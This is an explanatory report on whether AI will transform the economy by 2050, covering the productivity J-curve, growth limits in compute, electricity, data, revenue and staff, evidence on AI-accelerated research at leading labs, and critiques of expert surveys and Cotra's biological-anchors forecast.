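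Suppose a firm has 100 people who each make one unit a year. Ten of them spend a year redesigning the work, and afterwards everyone can make 1.2 units a year.

| | People making units | People redesigning work | Measured output | Output including the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| During the redesign | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Afterwards | 100 | 0 | 120 | 120 |

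Measured output per person falls by 10% during the redesign and then rises by a third from that low, while the true gain is 20%. An economist who stopped measuring during the redesign would conclude that the technology had made the firm less productive.

Humlum and Vestergaard think Denmark may be in such a dip. At workplaces with AI initiatives, about 17% of chatbot users had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output or fitting the tools into existing work, while pay and hours had not changed. But their data on firms' finances ended in 2022, so they could not test whether productivity at those workplaces had fallen.

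The J-curve theory can be used to explain away almost any disappointing figure, because productivity would also be flat if AI were not very useful. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by recording how many hours firms spend on training and redesign, and following the same firms for years. If the J-curve is right, firms that invest heavily should at first fall behind similar firms and later overtake them. The hours would also help researchers estimate how much output goes uncounted. If firms spend only 1% of their working time on redesign, the uncounted output is probably only about 1% of what they produce, which is too little to hide a large gain.

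For the J-curve to hold, the hours that firms put into using AI also have to fall eventually. Redesigning a claims department is an investment, but checking every letter that a chatbot writes is a running cost, and if the checking never ends, the promised rise in productivity may never come. Electricity took decades to raise productivity, so believers in the J-curve could always ask for more time unless they name a date in advance. If most firms that rebuilt their work around AI in 2024 still produced no more per hour than their competitors in 2034, it would be hard to keep explaining the lack of gains as a temporary dip.

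## Whether progress can continue at this pace

Firms that take ten years to reorganise around AI will be using the models available then, so their gains depend on how long the models keep improving. Recent improvement has come from rapid growth in computing power, electricity, training data, money and research.

### Computing power and electricity

The computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest estimate, at about 940 septillion calculations (a septillion is 1 followed by 24 zeros). About half of the notable models, including many of the newest, have no estimate, so the recent trend is less certain.

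Total AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson). But *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in total capacity will slow to match.

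Training runs can outgrow the supply of chips only by taking a larger share of it. If the largest run uses 2% of the world's AI computing power, and runs grow 4.3-fold a year while supply grows 2.5-fold, the largest run will need all of it in about seven years. Long before then, developers would have to take chips away from paying customers, so growth in training will probably have to slow within five years. The scaling law requires a hundredfold increase in computation to halve a model's removable error. That increase takes about three years if training computation grows 4.3-fold a year, and five if it grows 2.5-fold, the same rate as supply.

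The electricity needed for training has doubled roughly every year, according to Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026) summarises. At that rate, a site that draws one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, would draw 32 gigawatts after five years and more than the world's electricity supply after twelve.

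The International Energy Agency expects electricity use to grow much more slowly for data centres as a whole. *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable, November 2026) reports that the agency projects their use will double by 2030 to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year, about 3% of the electricity the world uses now. The most immediate limits are local. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what their grids can support, and power equipment, memory and chip packaging are scarce.

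That projection is hard to reconcile with the growth in chips' computing power. The agency attributes about three quarters of the increase to AI. If AI used a fifth of data centres' electricity at the start, its use would grow almost fivefold by 2030. Computing power growing 2.5-fold a year would increase about a hundredfold in five years, so chips would have to do about 20 times as much computing per unit of electricity. Unless they improve that quickly, either the agency's projection is too low or computing power will grow more slowly.

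Better use of chips can partly make up for a shortage of them. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### Training data

According to Stanford's index, training sets for language models were doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. People don't write new text nearly that fast, and Narayanan argues that developers may already have used up the text on the internet.

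Better data has been a large source of progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of the public model designs and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data cut the computation needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12, while better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Much of the gain from data came from collecting more of the web and filtering it better, but filtering can improve a fixed stock of text only so much.

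The result may not hold for the largest models. GPT-6 Astra used about 94 million times as much computation as the largest models in the experiment, and bad text probably harms large models less. Patel and Han also think new designs mattered mainly because they made huge training runs possible.

Developers are already using model-generated text. Patel and Han didn't test how well this works, but they have no particular reason to think it will fail. It should keep working longest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can discard wrong answers. In fields without such checks, the shortage of human data could slow progress within five years.

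### Money and research ideas

The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. By August 2026 it had grown another 3.5-fold, from $30 billion to $105 billion, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). If it kept tripling every year, it would reach about $25 trillion in 2031, nearly the size of today's American economy. Growth therefore has to slow a great deal within five years.

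Revenue growth may have begun to slow. Fortune (November 2026) reported from a securities filing that Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, after 144% in the second. Growing 47% every quarter would still multiply revenue almost fivefold in a year. But the company also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, equal to 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Money could therefore run short more suddenly than any other input to AI progress, even if the models are still improving, because investors can change their minds in a week.

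Research reduces the need for all the other inputs. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of how fast the computation needed for the same result falls as methods improve, and in all three it halves every six to eight months. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) inferred one of these estimates in *The Price of Progress* from the falling price of running models, after allowing for cheaper hardware.

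However, ideas tend to get harder to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that developers can make only once: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and data. Companies have kept up the pace partly by hiring, and staff numbers at the leading laboratories have grown about 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, a laboratory with 5,000 employees would need more than 320,000 in five years.

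### Limits within five years and over thirty

| Input | Recent growth per year | Total growth if that lasted five years | Likely first obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of new chips | 2.5-fold | About 100-fold | Chip packaging and memory |
| Electricity for training | 2-fold | 32-fold | Grid connections |
| Training text | 2.8-fold | About 180-fold | The amount people have written |
| AI companies' revenue | At least 3-fold | At least 240-fold | Customers' budgets and investors' patience |
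| Research staff | 2.3-fold | About 64-fold | The number of skilled people |

All these obstacles could slow growth within five years. The longer-run limits are the total energy supply, the share of the world's economic output that people will spend on AI, and the difficulty of finding new ideas.

A sharp slowdown is nearly certain within thirty years, but it is weak evidence that machine learning will stay mediocre. If computing power grew only 20% a year, far slower than today, it would still grow about 240-fold by 2056. If efficiency also improved by 20% a year, developers could train models with the equivalent of about 56,000 times today's computation. By the scaling law, that would cut the removable part of the error to about a fifth of its current size. This would be a large improvement, though nobody knows which abilities such a model would have.

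### OpenAI's pretraining record

AI could get around the shortage of researchers by doing the research itself. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published figures on how well 13 of the company's models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, predicted text from OpenAI's own code (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). The figures are each model's loss after pre-training and before reinforcement learning.

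METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the record and reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. This means that the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year before the change and 17% a year after it. Scaling laws would normally predict a slowdown.

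Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, thinks the record confirms that pre-training still works. The record is much weaker evidence that AI caused the improvement. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years. Its president described the model that arrived around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. A company that fixes an old problem and then uses its accumulated chips and ideas would produce a similar jump without help from AI.

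The size of the jump is also uncertain. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change OpenAI made between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how it splits text into tokens. If newer models split a passage into 80 long tokens instead of 100 short ones, the loss per token is 25% higher for equally good prediction. Failing to correct for this would hide some of the progress before 2026 and exaggerate the later acceleration. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

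Broader capability indexes show no such break. In a December note summarised in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR offers the hypothesis that models may differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers.

### Speed-ups at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before is more direct evidence, but outsiders can't check much of what it is based on. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR cited no decisive evidence of what caused the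 acceleration.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers another explanation. The pace of OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it began training models to reason, and then held steady. Nobody attributed that to AI doing the research, because the agents of the time were too weak. Anthropic's pace doubled in late 2025, so it may have gained from the same method a year later. If so, its pace should now stay roughly constant, whereas it should keep rising as the models improve if AI is driving the acceleration. A year or two of further results could help decide between the two explanations.

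Anthropic's staff also add eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. In one of METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions this makes each researcher more than twice as productive. But when code is easier to write, people also write code they would not have bothered with before, and METR (2026) warns that it is hard to infer research output from the amount of code.

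An experiment on choosing research steps avoids that problem. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 design experiments and draw conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Compared with the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts, Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing power, and that efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The result weakens the claim that models can only carry out other people's research plans. But someone had already chosen the eight problems, and deciding which problem is worth months of work may be harder to learn.

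Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its progress (*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Decrypt, October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the company credited one new model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

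The following month, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026). The two statements may be compatible. If AI doubles the amount of research while each advance becomes twice as hard, progress stays steady, although it would be slower without AI. The October report deserves more weight because it gives figures, unlike the interview remark. AI is almost certainly helping researchers, and it is plausible that it has doubled overall progress at one company, but this is unproven across the industry.

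### The bottleneck argument

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI does 90 days of that work ten times faster. Those 90 days shrink to nine and the other ten remain, so the project takes 19 days and goes about five times as fast. Even if AI made the 90 days of work instant, the other ten days would remain, so the project could go at most ten times as fast.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) apply this idea to the whole economy and call the slow tasks "weak links". Production requires many tasks that cannot easily replace one another, so the worst-performing ones hold back the rest. For example, if people in a laboratory need a week to decide which experiment to run, writing the code in half a second instead of one second gains them little. Jones and Tonetti conclude that automation will accelerate growth, but only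 gradually.

The usual reply is that the remaining 10% also shrinks. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of METR's time horizon automates about 60% of the research work that people still do. If people do 10% now, they will do about 4% after one doubling and 1.6% after two, which raises the maximum speed-up from 10 times to 25 and then 62. At the pace METR measured from 2023, two doublings take less than nine months.

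That reply is strong for work that resembles METR's tests, which come with clear instructions. But it assumes that a model with a longer time horizon can do every kind of shorter task. Newsroom America notes that choosing a new research direction is hard to train for because success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. If the last 10% consists mostly of such work, that 10% may shrink much more slowly.

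Automating more tasks isn't enough by itself either. With a fixed number of chips, each newly automated task takes computing power from the others, so models also have to need less computing power to run. Tadepalli's central estimate is that each doubling of the total research done so far makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. For acceleration to sustain itself, that figure must be at least 2. At 1.9, each round of progress would add less research capacity than the next round required, and growth would slow.

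AI research progress sustained itself in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, which assumed no growth in chips or human staff. He warns against reading this as a probability, because the data are noisy and come from past AI development. The result depends most on how fast the computing power needed to run AI falls. Progress never sustained itself in the fifth of simulations with the slowest decline, but did in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The model also leaves out possible shortages of computing power for training and experiments. The simulations are a good reason to take self-sustaining progress seriously, but they are not strong enough evidence to plan on it.

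### If one method stops working

Mowshowitz notes that loss barely changed between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The models still improved quickly in that time through reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning, so judging by loss alone would have led to the wrong conclusion that progress had stopped. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two models with roughly the same loss, GPT-4o, which scored 127 on a capability index, and o3, which scored 149. Epoch AI finds that its index rises about 14 points a year with reasoning models, compared with six without them.

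The newer method also had limits. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three of four measures around the time of the change. The exception was a test that gives models only five attempts at writing code and no outside tools. Developers had not focused on those conditions in training.

Pachocki has proposed that developers agree on limits to pre-training loss and wait at each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but pointed out that loss doesn't measure reinforcement learning. Companies that reached a limit could put more effort into that instead.

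Such switches don't always come quickly. Researchers were already training multi-layer neural networks in the late 1980s, using much the same method as today, but the breakthrough didn't come until 2012. Another wait of about 25 years would take up most of a thirty-year forecast. That seems unlikely, because researchers now have far more money, chips and people. But the change from pre-training to reasoning is only one example of a quick switch.

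All the current methods need chips and money, so a collapse in investment would slow them all at once and is a more likely cause of a general plateau than the failure of any one method. American funding for machine translation took about twenty years to recover after the ALPAC report. A recovery should be much quicker now, because OpenAI and Anthropic take in more than $100 billion a year, whereas researchers then had almost nothing useful to sell.

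## What forecasts for 2050 say and how far to trust them

Forecasting what machine learning will be doing in 2050 requires guessing how long the supply of chips and money will keep growing, whether new methods will turn up, and how quickly firms will change. Researchers, economists and professional forecasters have all tried. Several of their central estimates for when human-level AI will arrive fall close to 2050, but these estimates rely on different definitions of it, and small changes in a question can move the answer by decades.

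### Two questions with answers 69 years apart

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published in at least one of six leading AI venues. Respondents estimated when high-level machine intelligence would be possible, defined as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They were told to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider only whether such machines would be possible, not whether anyone would use them. Their combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

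Another question was about the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined answers gave a 10% chance of this by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines could do each of a surgeon's tasks better and more cheaply, they could presumably do the surgeon's job. Full automation should therefore be possible as soon as high-level machine intelligence is. Yet the surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023 all forecast full automation more than sixty years later than high-level machine intelligence, and Grace and colleagues do not know why.

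The order of the questions may have mattered. Before the question about all labour, respondents estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. If they had just pictured ten very hard jobs and gave each an independent 93% chance of being automatable by 2047, they should give only a 48% chance that all ten would be. Someone who reads "every task" without those earlier questions may think mostly of ordinary office work.

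Respondents may also think a job involves more than its tasks, such as taking responsibility when something goes wrong. Only the first question told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but that probably explains little of the gap unless many respondents thought such a disruption was likely.

The 2116 date is also less typical of individual opinions than it sounds. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. If 40% of people were certain of full automation by 2060 and the rest were certain it would come after 2150, the average would not reach 50% until after 2150.

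Smaller changes in wording also affected the forecasts. Half the respondents estimated the chance of reaching a milestone by given years, and the other half estimated when that chance would reach given levels. For high-level machine intelligence, the first method put the 50% point at about 2057, 34 years away, and the second put it at about 2040, 17 years away. Grace and colleagues also asked people how far their own area had come towards human level since they started working in it. Extrapolating from those answers gave a median of 19 more years, or about 2042.

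Journalists and AI companies that quote only 2047 make researchers' views seem far more settled than they are. Researchers' answers to one question imply that human-level machines are more likely than not by 2056, while their answers to the other imply that such machines are unlikely by then.

### The expert panel's AGI dates

The LEAP panel, which had underestimated AI's chances on the Millennium Prize problems in 2025, gave dates for AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI here means an AI system on sale that meets two conditions:

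- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human work.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, a 50% chance that they would agree by 2050. Together, these figures imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (80% × 50%).

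| By the end of | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

On these figures, the overall chance passes 50% in about 2057, not 2050, though this is approximate because the two medians may come from different people. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047, which implies about a 40% chance by then.

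AGI as defined for the panel is easier to reach than the researchers' high-level machine intelligence, because it excludes physical work and can cost more than a human worker. Yet the panel gave it a lower chance by 2050 than the researchers gave the harder target by 2047, despite having seen more than two further years of rapid progress. The panel includes economists and policy specialists as well as computer scientists, which may explain part of the difference, and the wording of the questions probably explains some of it.

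Panellists also rated AI's likely importance in 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. The remaining chance, about 30%, is that AI will matter less than electricity did, which is the outcome closest to lasting mediocrity.

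Those averages are somewhat inconsistent with the AGI dates. Experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as agriculture, but only about a 20% chance of AGI by then. Some may think AI could transform society without meeting the definition of AGI. Also, the 35% is an average, which a few very confident people can pull up, while the 20% comes from medians.

Among people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the average expected level of AI's importance rose slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Most individual answers hardly changed, with 74% staying within one level.

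Even a single panellist's answer covers a wide range. Murphy and colleagues found that about half the variation in the panel's 2025 forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

### Predicting what other experts will say

The panel's AGI question is whether most panellists will agree that AGI exists, which is different from whether it will exist. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the blogger titotal, uses an earlier question about "rapid" progress by 2030 to show how much the two probabilities can differ. A panellist might put the chance of rapid progress at 23%, and think the panel would recognise it 90% of the time but would also report it 20% of the time when it had not happened. She should then give a 36% chance (0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2) that the panel will report rapid progress.

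Under the same assumptions about the panel's mistakes, an answer of 80% would mean a panellist believed AGI had about an 86% chance of arriving before 2100. The difference is modest, but the AI effect could distort the dates more. If the panel took ten years to accept that AGI existed, a panellist who expected AGI in 2040 should answer 2050.

The 2025 question had a worse flaw. It asked what percentage of panellists would choose each of three scenarios, but the institute reported the answers as the probabilities of those scenarios. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) compared this to an election, where expecting a candidate to get 55% of the vote is not the same as giving that candidate a 55% chance of winning. The institute corrected its report after Bouchard and titotal complained. The 2026 question asks for a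 probability, so this objection doesn't apply to the AGI dates.

The institute has a reasonable defence for asking people to predict the panel's verdict. People in 2030 may still disagree about how fast AI has progressed, but anyone can count the votes, so the institute can score the forecasts and reward accuracy. Ezra Karger, who works on the panel, adds that even someone who would call progress rapid whatever happened could usefully predict everyone else's answers. titotal suggests asking panellists both what they believe and what verdict they predict, which would add a question to a long survey but remove most of the ambiguity.

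Bouchard also gives an extreme example of how wording can affect estimates of small probabilities. In a 2023 survey by the same institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people gave a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they gave odds and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. The effect should be much smaller for AGI, because its probability is not tiny, but the example is a good reason to distrust any forecast based on one version of a question.

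### What economists expect

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive don't cover its effect on the economy, so Karger and colleagues asked economists, staff of AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public to forecast American economic growth in 2030 and 2050. The median forecast in every group was about 2.5% a year, compared with 1.7% in a typical official or private long-run forecast.

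They then asked what would happen if AI had progressed rapidly by 2030. In that scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical work, does years of research in months or days, and can control robots that help in any home or factory. It does all this as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Economists still expected growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050.

An economy that produces $100 in 2030 would produce $164 in 2050 if it grew by 2.5% a year, and $199, or 21% more, if it grew by 3.5%. Economies have grown that fast before, notably after the Second World War. Karger and colleagues also cite a model of an economy after AGI in which productivity could grow by more than 18% a year. At 18%, the same $100 would become about $2,700 by 2050.

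Economists expected larger changes in work and wealth. They forecast that if AI progressed rapidly, the share of adults who have or want a job would fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and the richest tenth of households would own 80% of all wealth. Across the groups surveyed, experts attributed about half of that fall, or roughly ten million jobs, to AI. Much of the rest would come from an ageing population.

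The growth forecast of 3.5% is surprisingly low for a world in which machines can do most work for what human labor costs. Economists pointed to slow adoption, shortages of infrastructure, government policy and the history of earlier technologies. These could all hold growth back for years, but it is less clear that they would do so for twenty. Respondents may also have found the scenario too strange to think through. Their forecasts for it varied much more than their ordinary forecasts, so the median alone understates the uncertainty.

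Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mostly because they expected very capable AI to have different effects on it, rather than because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive. Two economists who agree that rapid progress would add one point to growth, but give it a 20% and a 40% chance, would differ by only 0.2 points in their overall forecasts. If both gave it a 30% chance, but one expected it to add one point and the other ten, they would differ by 2.7 points.

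This weakens the common idea that better models will change sceptics' minds. An economist could accept every mathematical result of 2026 and still forecast 2.5% growth. On average, economists already gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid progress by 2030. Bouchard thinks scenarios like these push people's answers upwards, because even the slowest includes robots that can unload dishwashers in some homes. Murphy replied that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened.

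AI researchers also distinguish between the arrival of human-level machines and their effects. The median respondent to Grace and colleagues' survey gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and an 80% chance within thirty years. If the machines arrived in 2047, much of their effect could come after 2050.

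### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra tried to calculate a date rather than rely on opinion. Her 2020 model estimated when a company could afford to train a "transformative" AI, one that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains how the model worked.

Cotra first estimated how many calculations the training would take with the methods of 2020. Nobody knew, so she used six comparisons with biology and gave each a weight. For three of them, she assumed a neural network that does about as much computing per second as a human brain. These three differ in how long it takes to tell whether a change to the network's behaviour helped. The longer this takes, the more calculations the training needs.

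| What training requires | Calculations | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| As much computing as a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| A brain-like network with feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| A network with as many weights as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| A brain-like network with feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| A brain-like network with feedback after weeks or years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
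| As much computing as all nervous systems have done since neurons evolved | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covered the possibility that all six figures were much too low. To project how soon developers could afford the computation needed, she assumed better methods would halve that amount every two to three years, the price of computing would halve every two and a half years, and spending on a training run would rise to at most 1% of the largest country's GDP. The model gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Its median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid false precision.

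*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, from Astral Codex Ten, compared Cotra's model with events in 2026. Cotra had been close on spending and the price of computing, so she more or less predicted the boom in data centres. She did not account for companies running each training job for longer. Her big mistake was expecting training methods to become about 30% more efficient each year, when they became about three times as efficient each year. Over ten years, the first rate would multiply efficiency by 14 and the second by 59,000.

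Cotra based her estimate of how fast methods would improve mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate than this, reasoning that a transformative AI would be harder to improve than a program for one narrow task. Later research found that methods improve faster on hard tasks, where researchers have not yet used up the easy gains. Even the original study's rate, about 70% a year, would have been much too slow. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this than on any other main input.

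GPT-3, the leading model in 2020, took about 10²³ calculations to train. The requirement Cotra weighted most heavily, 3 × 10³⁴, is 300 billion times larger. Astral Codex Ten puts the expected growth in computation, adjusted for better methods, at 3.6-fold a year and the actual growth at 10.7-fold. By a rough calculation, training would reach that requirement in about 2041 at the expected rate and about 2031 at the actual rate. Cotra's own date was later because she expected spending to slow and gave some weight to much larger requirements.

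### What the corrected model says

In 2023 Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model to include AI that speeds up its own development, and his version gave a date of about 2040 for automating the whole economy. John Crox reran Davidson's model with newer data in *Takeoff speeds update* in 2025. Faster growth in computing and methods moved the date to late 2034. Crox then added an estimate that AI could already automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, which moved it to 2028. After allowing for growth to slow, he settled on an average of about 2030.

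The first change is based on measurements, but the second depends heavily on judgement. Crox thought AI could plausibly automate anywhere from 1% to 10% of research tasks, and admitted that the figure was hard to base on data. His most aggressive version put full automation in 2026, which has not happened, and his most cautious one puts it in 2035.

Replacing one number in Cotra's forecast with a better one doesn't show that the method was sound, because anyone can repair an old forecast after seeing which input failed. In 2020 the model gave less than a 10% chance of dates as early as those that many forecasters now favour. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety company Apollo Research, thought it was overconfident because it treated uncertain growth rates as fixed values. A version that let methods improve by anywhere from 30% to 200% a year would have produced a much wider range of dates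 and reflected the uncertainty better.

A reader on Astral Codex Ten argued that Cotra's answer was also shaped by what seemed respectable to say, and that if one input had been higher, she would have adjusted another to keep a reasonable-sounding date. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, answered that she had only one usable study of progress in methods, so she had little freedom to choose. The reader pointed out that she found about five other reasons to shorten her forecast in 2022. Neither side can prove its case, but even a detailed calculation can leave its author plenty of room for judgement.

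In that 2022 revision, Cotra moved her median from 2050 to about 2040. She had decided that automating AI research would be enough to set off very fast progress, so AI would not need to do almost every remote job to be transformative. She also found that a dollar bought nearly ten times as much computing in 2020 as she had estimated.

Cotra's short-range forecasts have also changed quickly. In January 2026, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year, and a 5% chance of AI that beats top human experts. She also gave an 80% chance that the best model's 50% time horizon would be under 40 hours. By March, she was guessing more than 100 hours. Someone who changes a one-year forecast that much within weeks cannot know much about the exact year a thirty-year forecast will come true.

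### How much the dates move

| Forecast | First date | Later dates |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers: high-level machine intelligence | 2061 (asked in 2016) | 2060 (2022), 2047 (2023) |
| Researchers: full automation of labour | 2136 (2016) | 2164 (2022), 2116 (2023) |
| Cotra: transformative AI | 2050 (2020) | 2040 (2022) |

The forecast date for full automation, when machines will be able to do every job, moved 28 years later over six years, then 48 years earlier in just over one year. Some change was reasonable because ChatGPT appeared between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but no discovery in those years seems important enough to justify a shift of half a century. Most respondents probably had no firm view of the next century, so a change in mood or in who replied could shift the result a lot.

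If someone can predict which way their forecast will move next, they should move it now. Suppose an expert's median is 2050, and she thinks next year's evidence has an 80% chance of moving it to 2040 and a 20% chance of moving it to 2060. These average 2044, so 2050 is already too late. The researchers' date for high-level machine intelligence and Cotra's date have both moved earlier, which suggests that the researchers and Cotra reacted too slowly. But Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates moved later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026, so it isn't safe to assume that every date will keep moving earlier.

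The panel's short-range forecasts are another reason to suspect that its dates are too late. In spring 2026 the median expert expected the best 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but Claude Mythos Preview had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The same experts gave AI an even chance of reaching eight hours by 2030. If the horizon kept doubling every 89 days, it would pass eight hours around September 2026. The horizon is measured on tidy software tasks, though, and AI could master those well before it could do 90% of the work in every office job.

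All the main surveys also ended before the autumn of 2026, when AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem and helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, and METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. How much these events should change the panel's 40% chance of AGI by 2050 depends on how much more likely they were if AGI arrives by then than if it does not. The chance rises to 57% if they were twice as likely, and to 44% if they were only 1.2 times as likely.

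A figure near the first is reasonable for someone who expects skill at proofs to carry over to most other work, and one near the second for someone who agrees with Marcus that success depends on automatic checking. Surveys taken in 2027 will show which of these experts choose, but not whether the experts are right.

Other events could push the dates back. The researchers' 2047 estimate assumes that science continues without major disruption, such as a large war or a long ban on training powerful models. If there is a 15% chance that such a disruption delays high-level machine intelligence until after 2047, the chance of reaching it by then falls from 50% to about 43%. Cotra's model also left out such events, even though only a few companies make the most advanced chips and governments could restrict these chips fairly easily.

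Long-range forecasts are therefore much better for estimating a range of dates than a particular year. A student who starts medical school now may still be working in 2060. The panel's figures imply roughly a 53% chance of AGI by then, and the autumn's results would raise that somewhat. At those odds, it would be unwise either to assume that a doctor's work will stay the same for a whole career or to give up medicine because machines will take over. The choice would be much the same whether the panel's median was 2047 or 2057.
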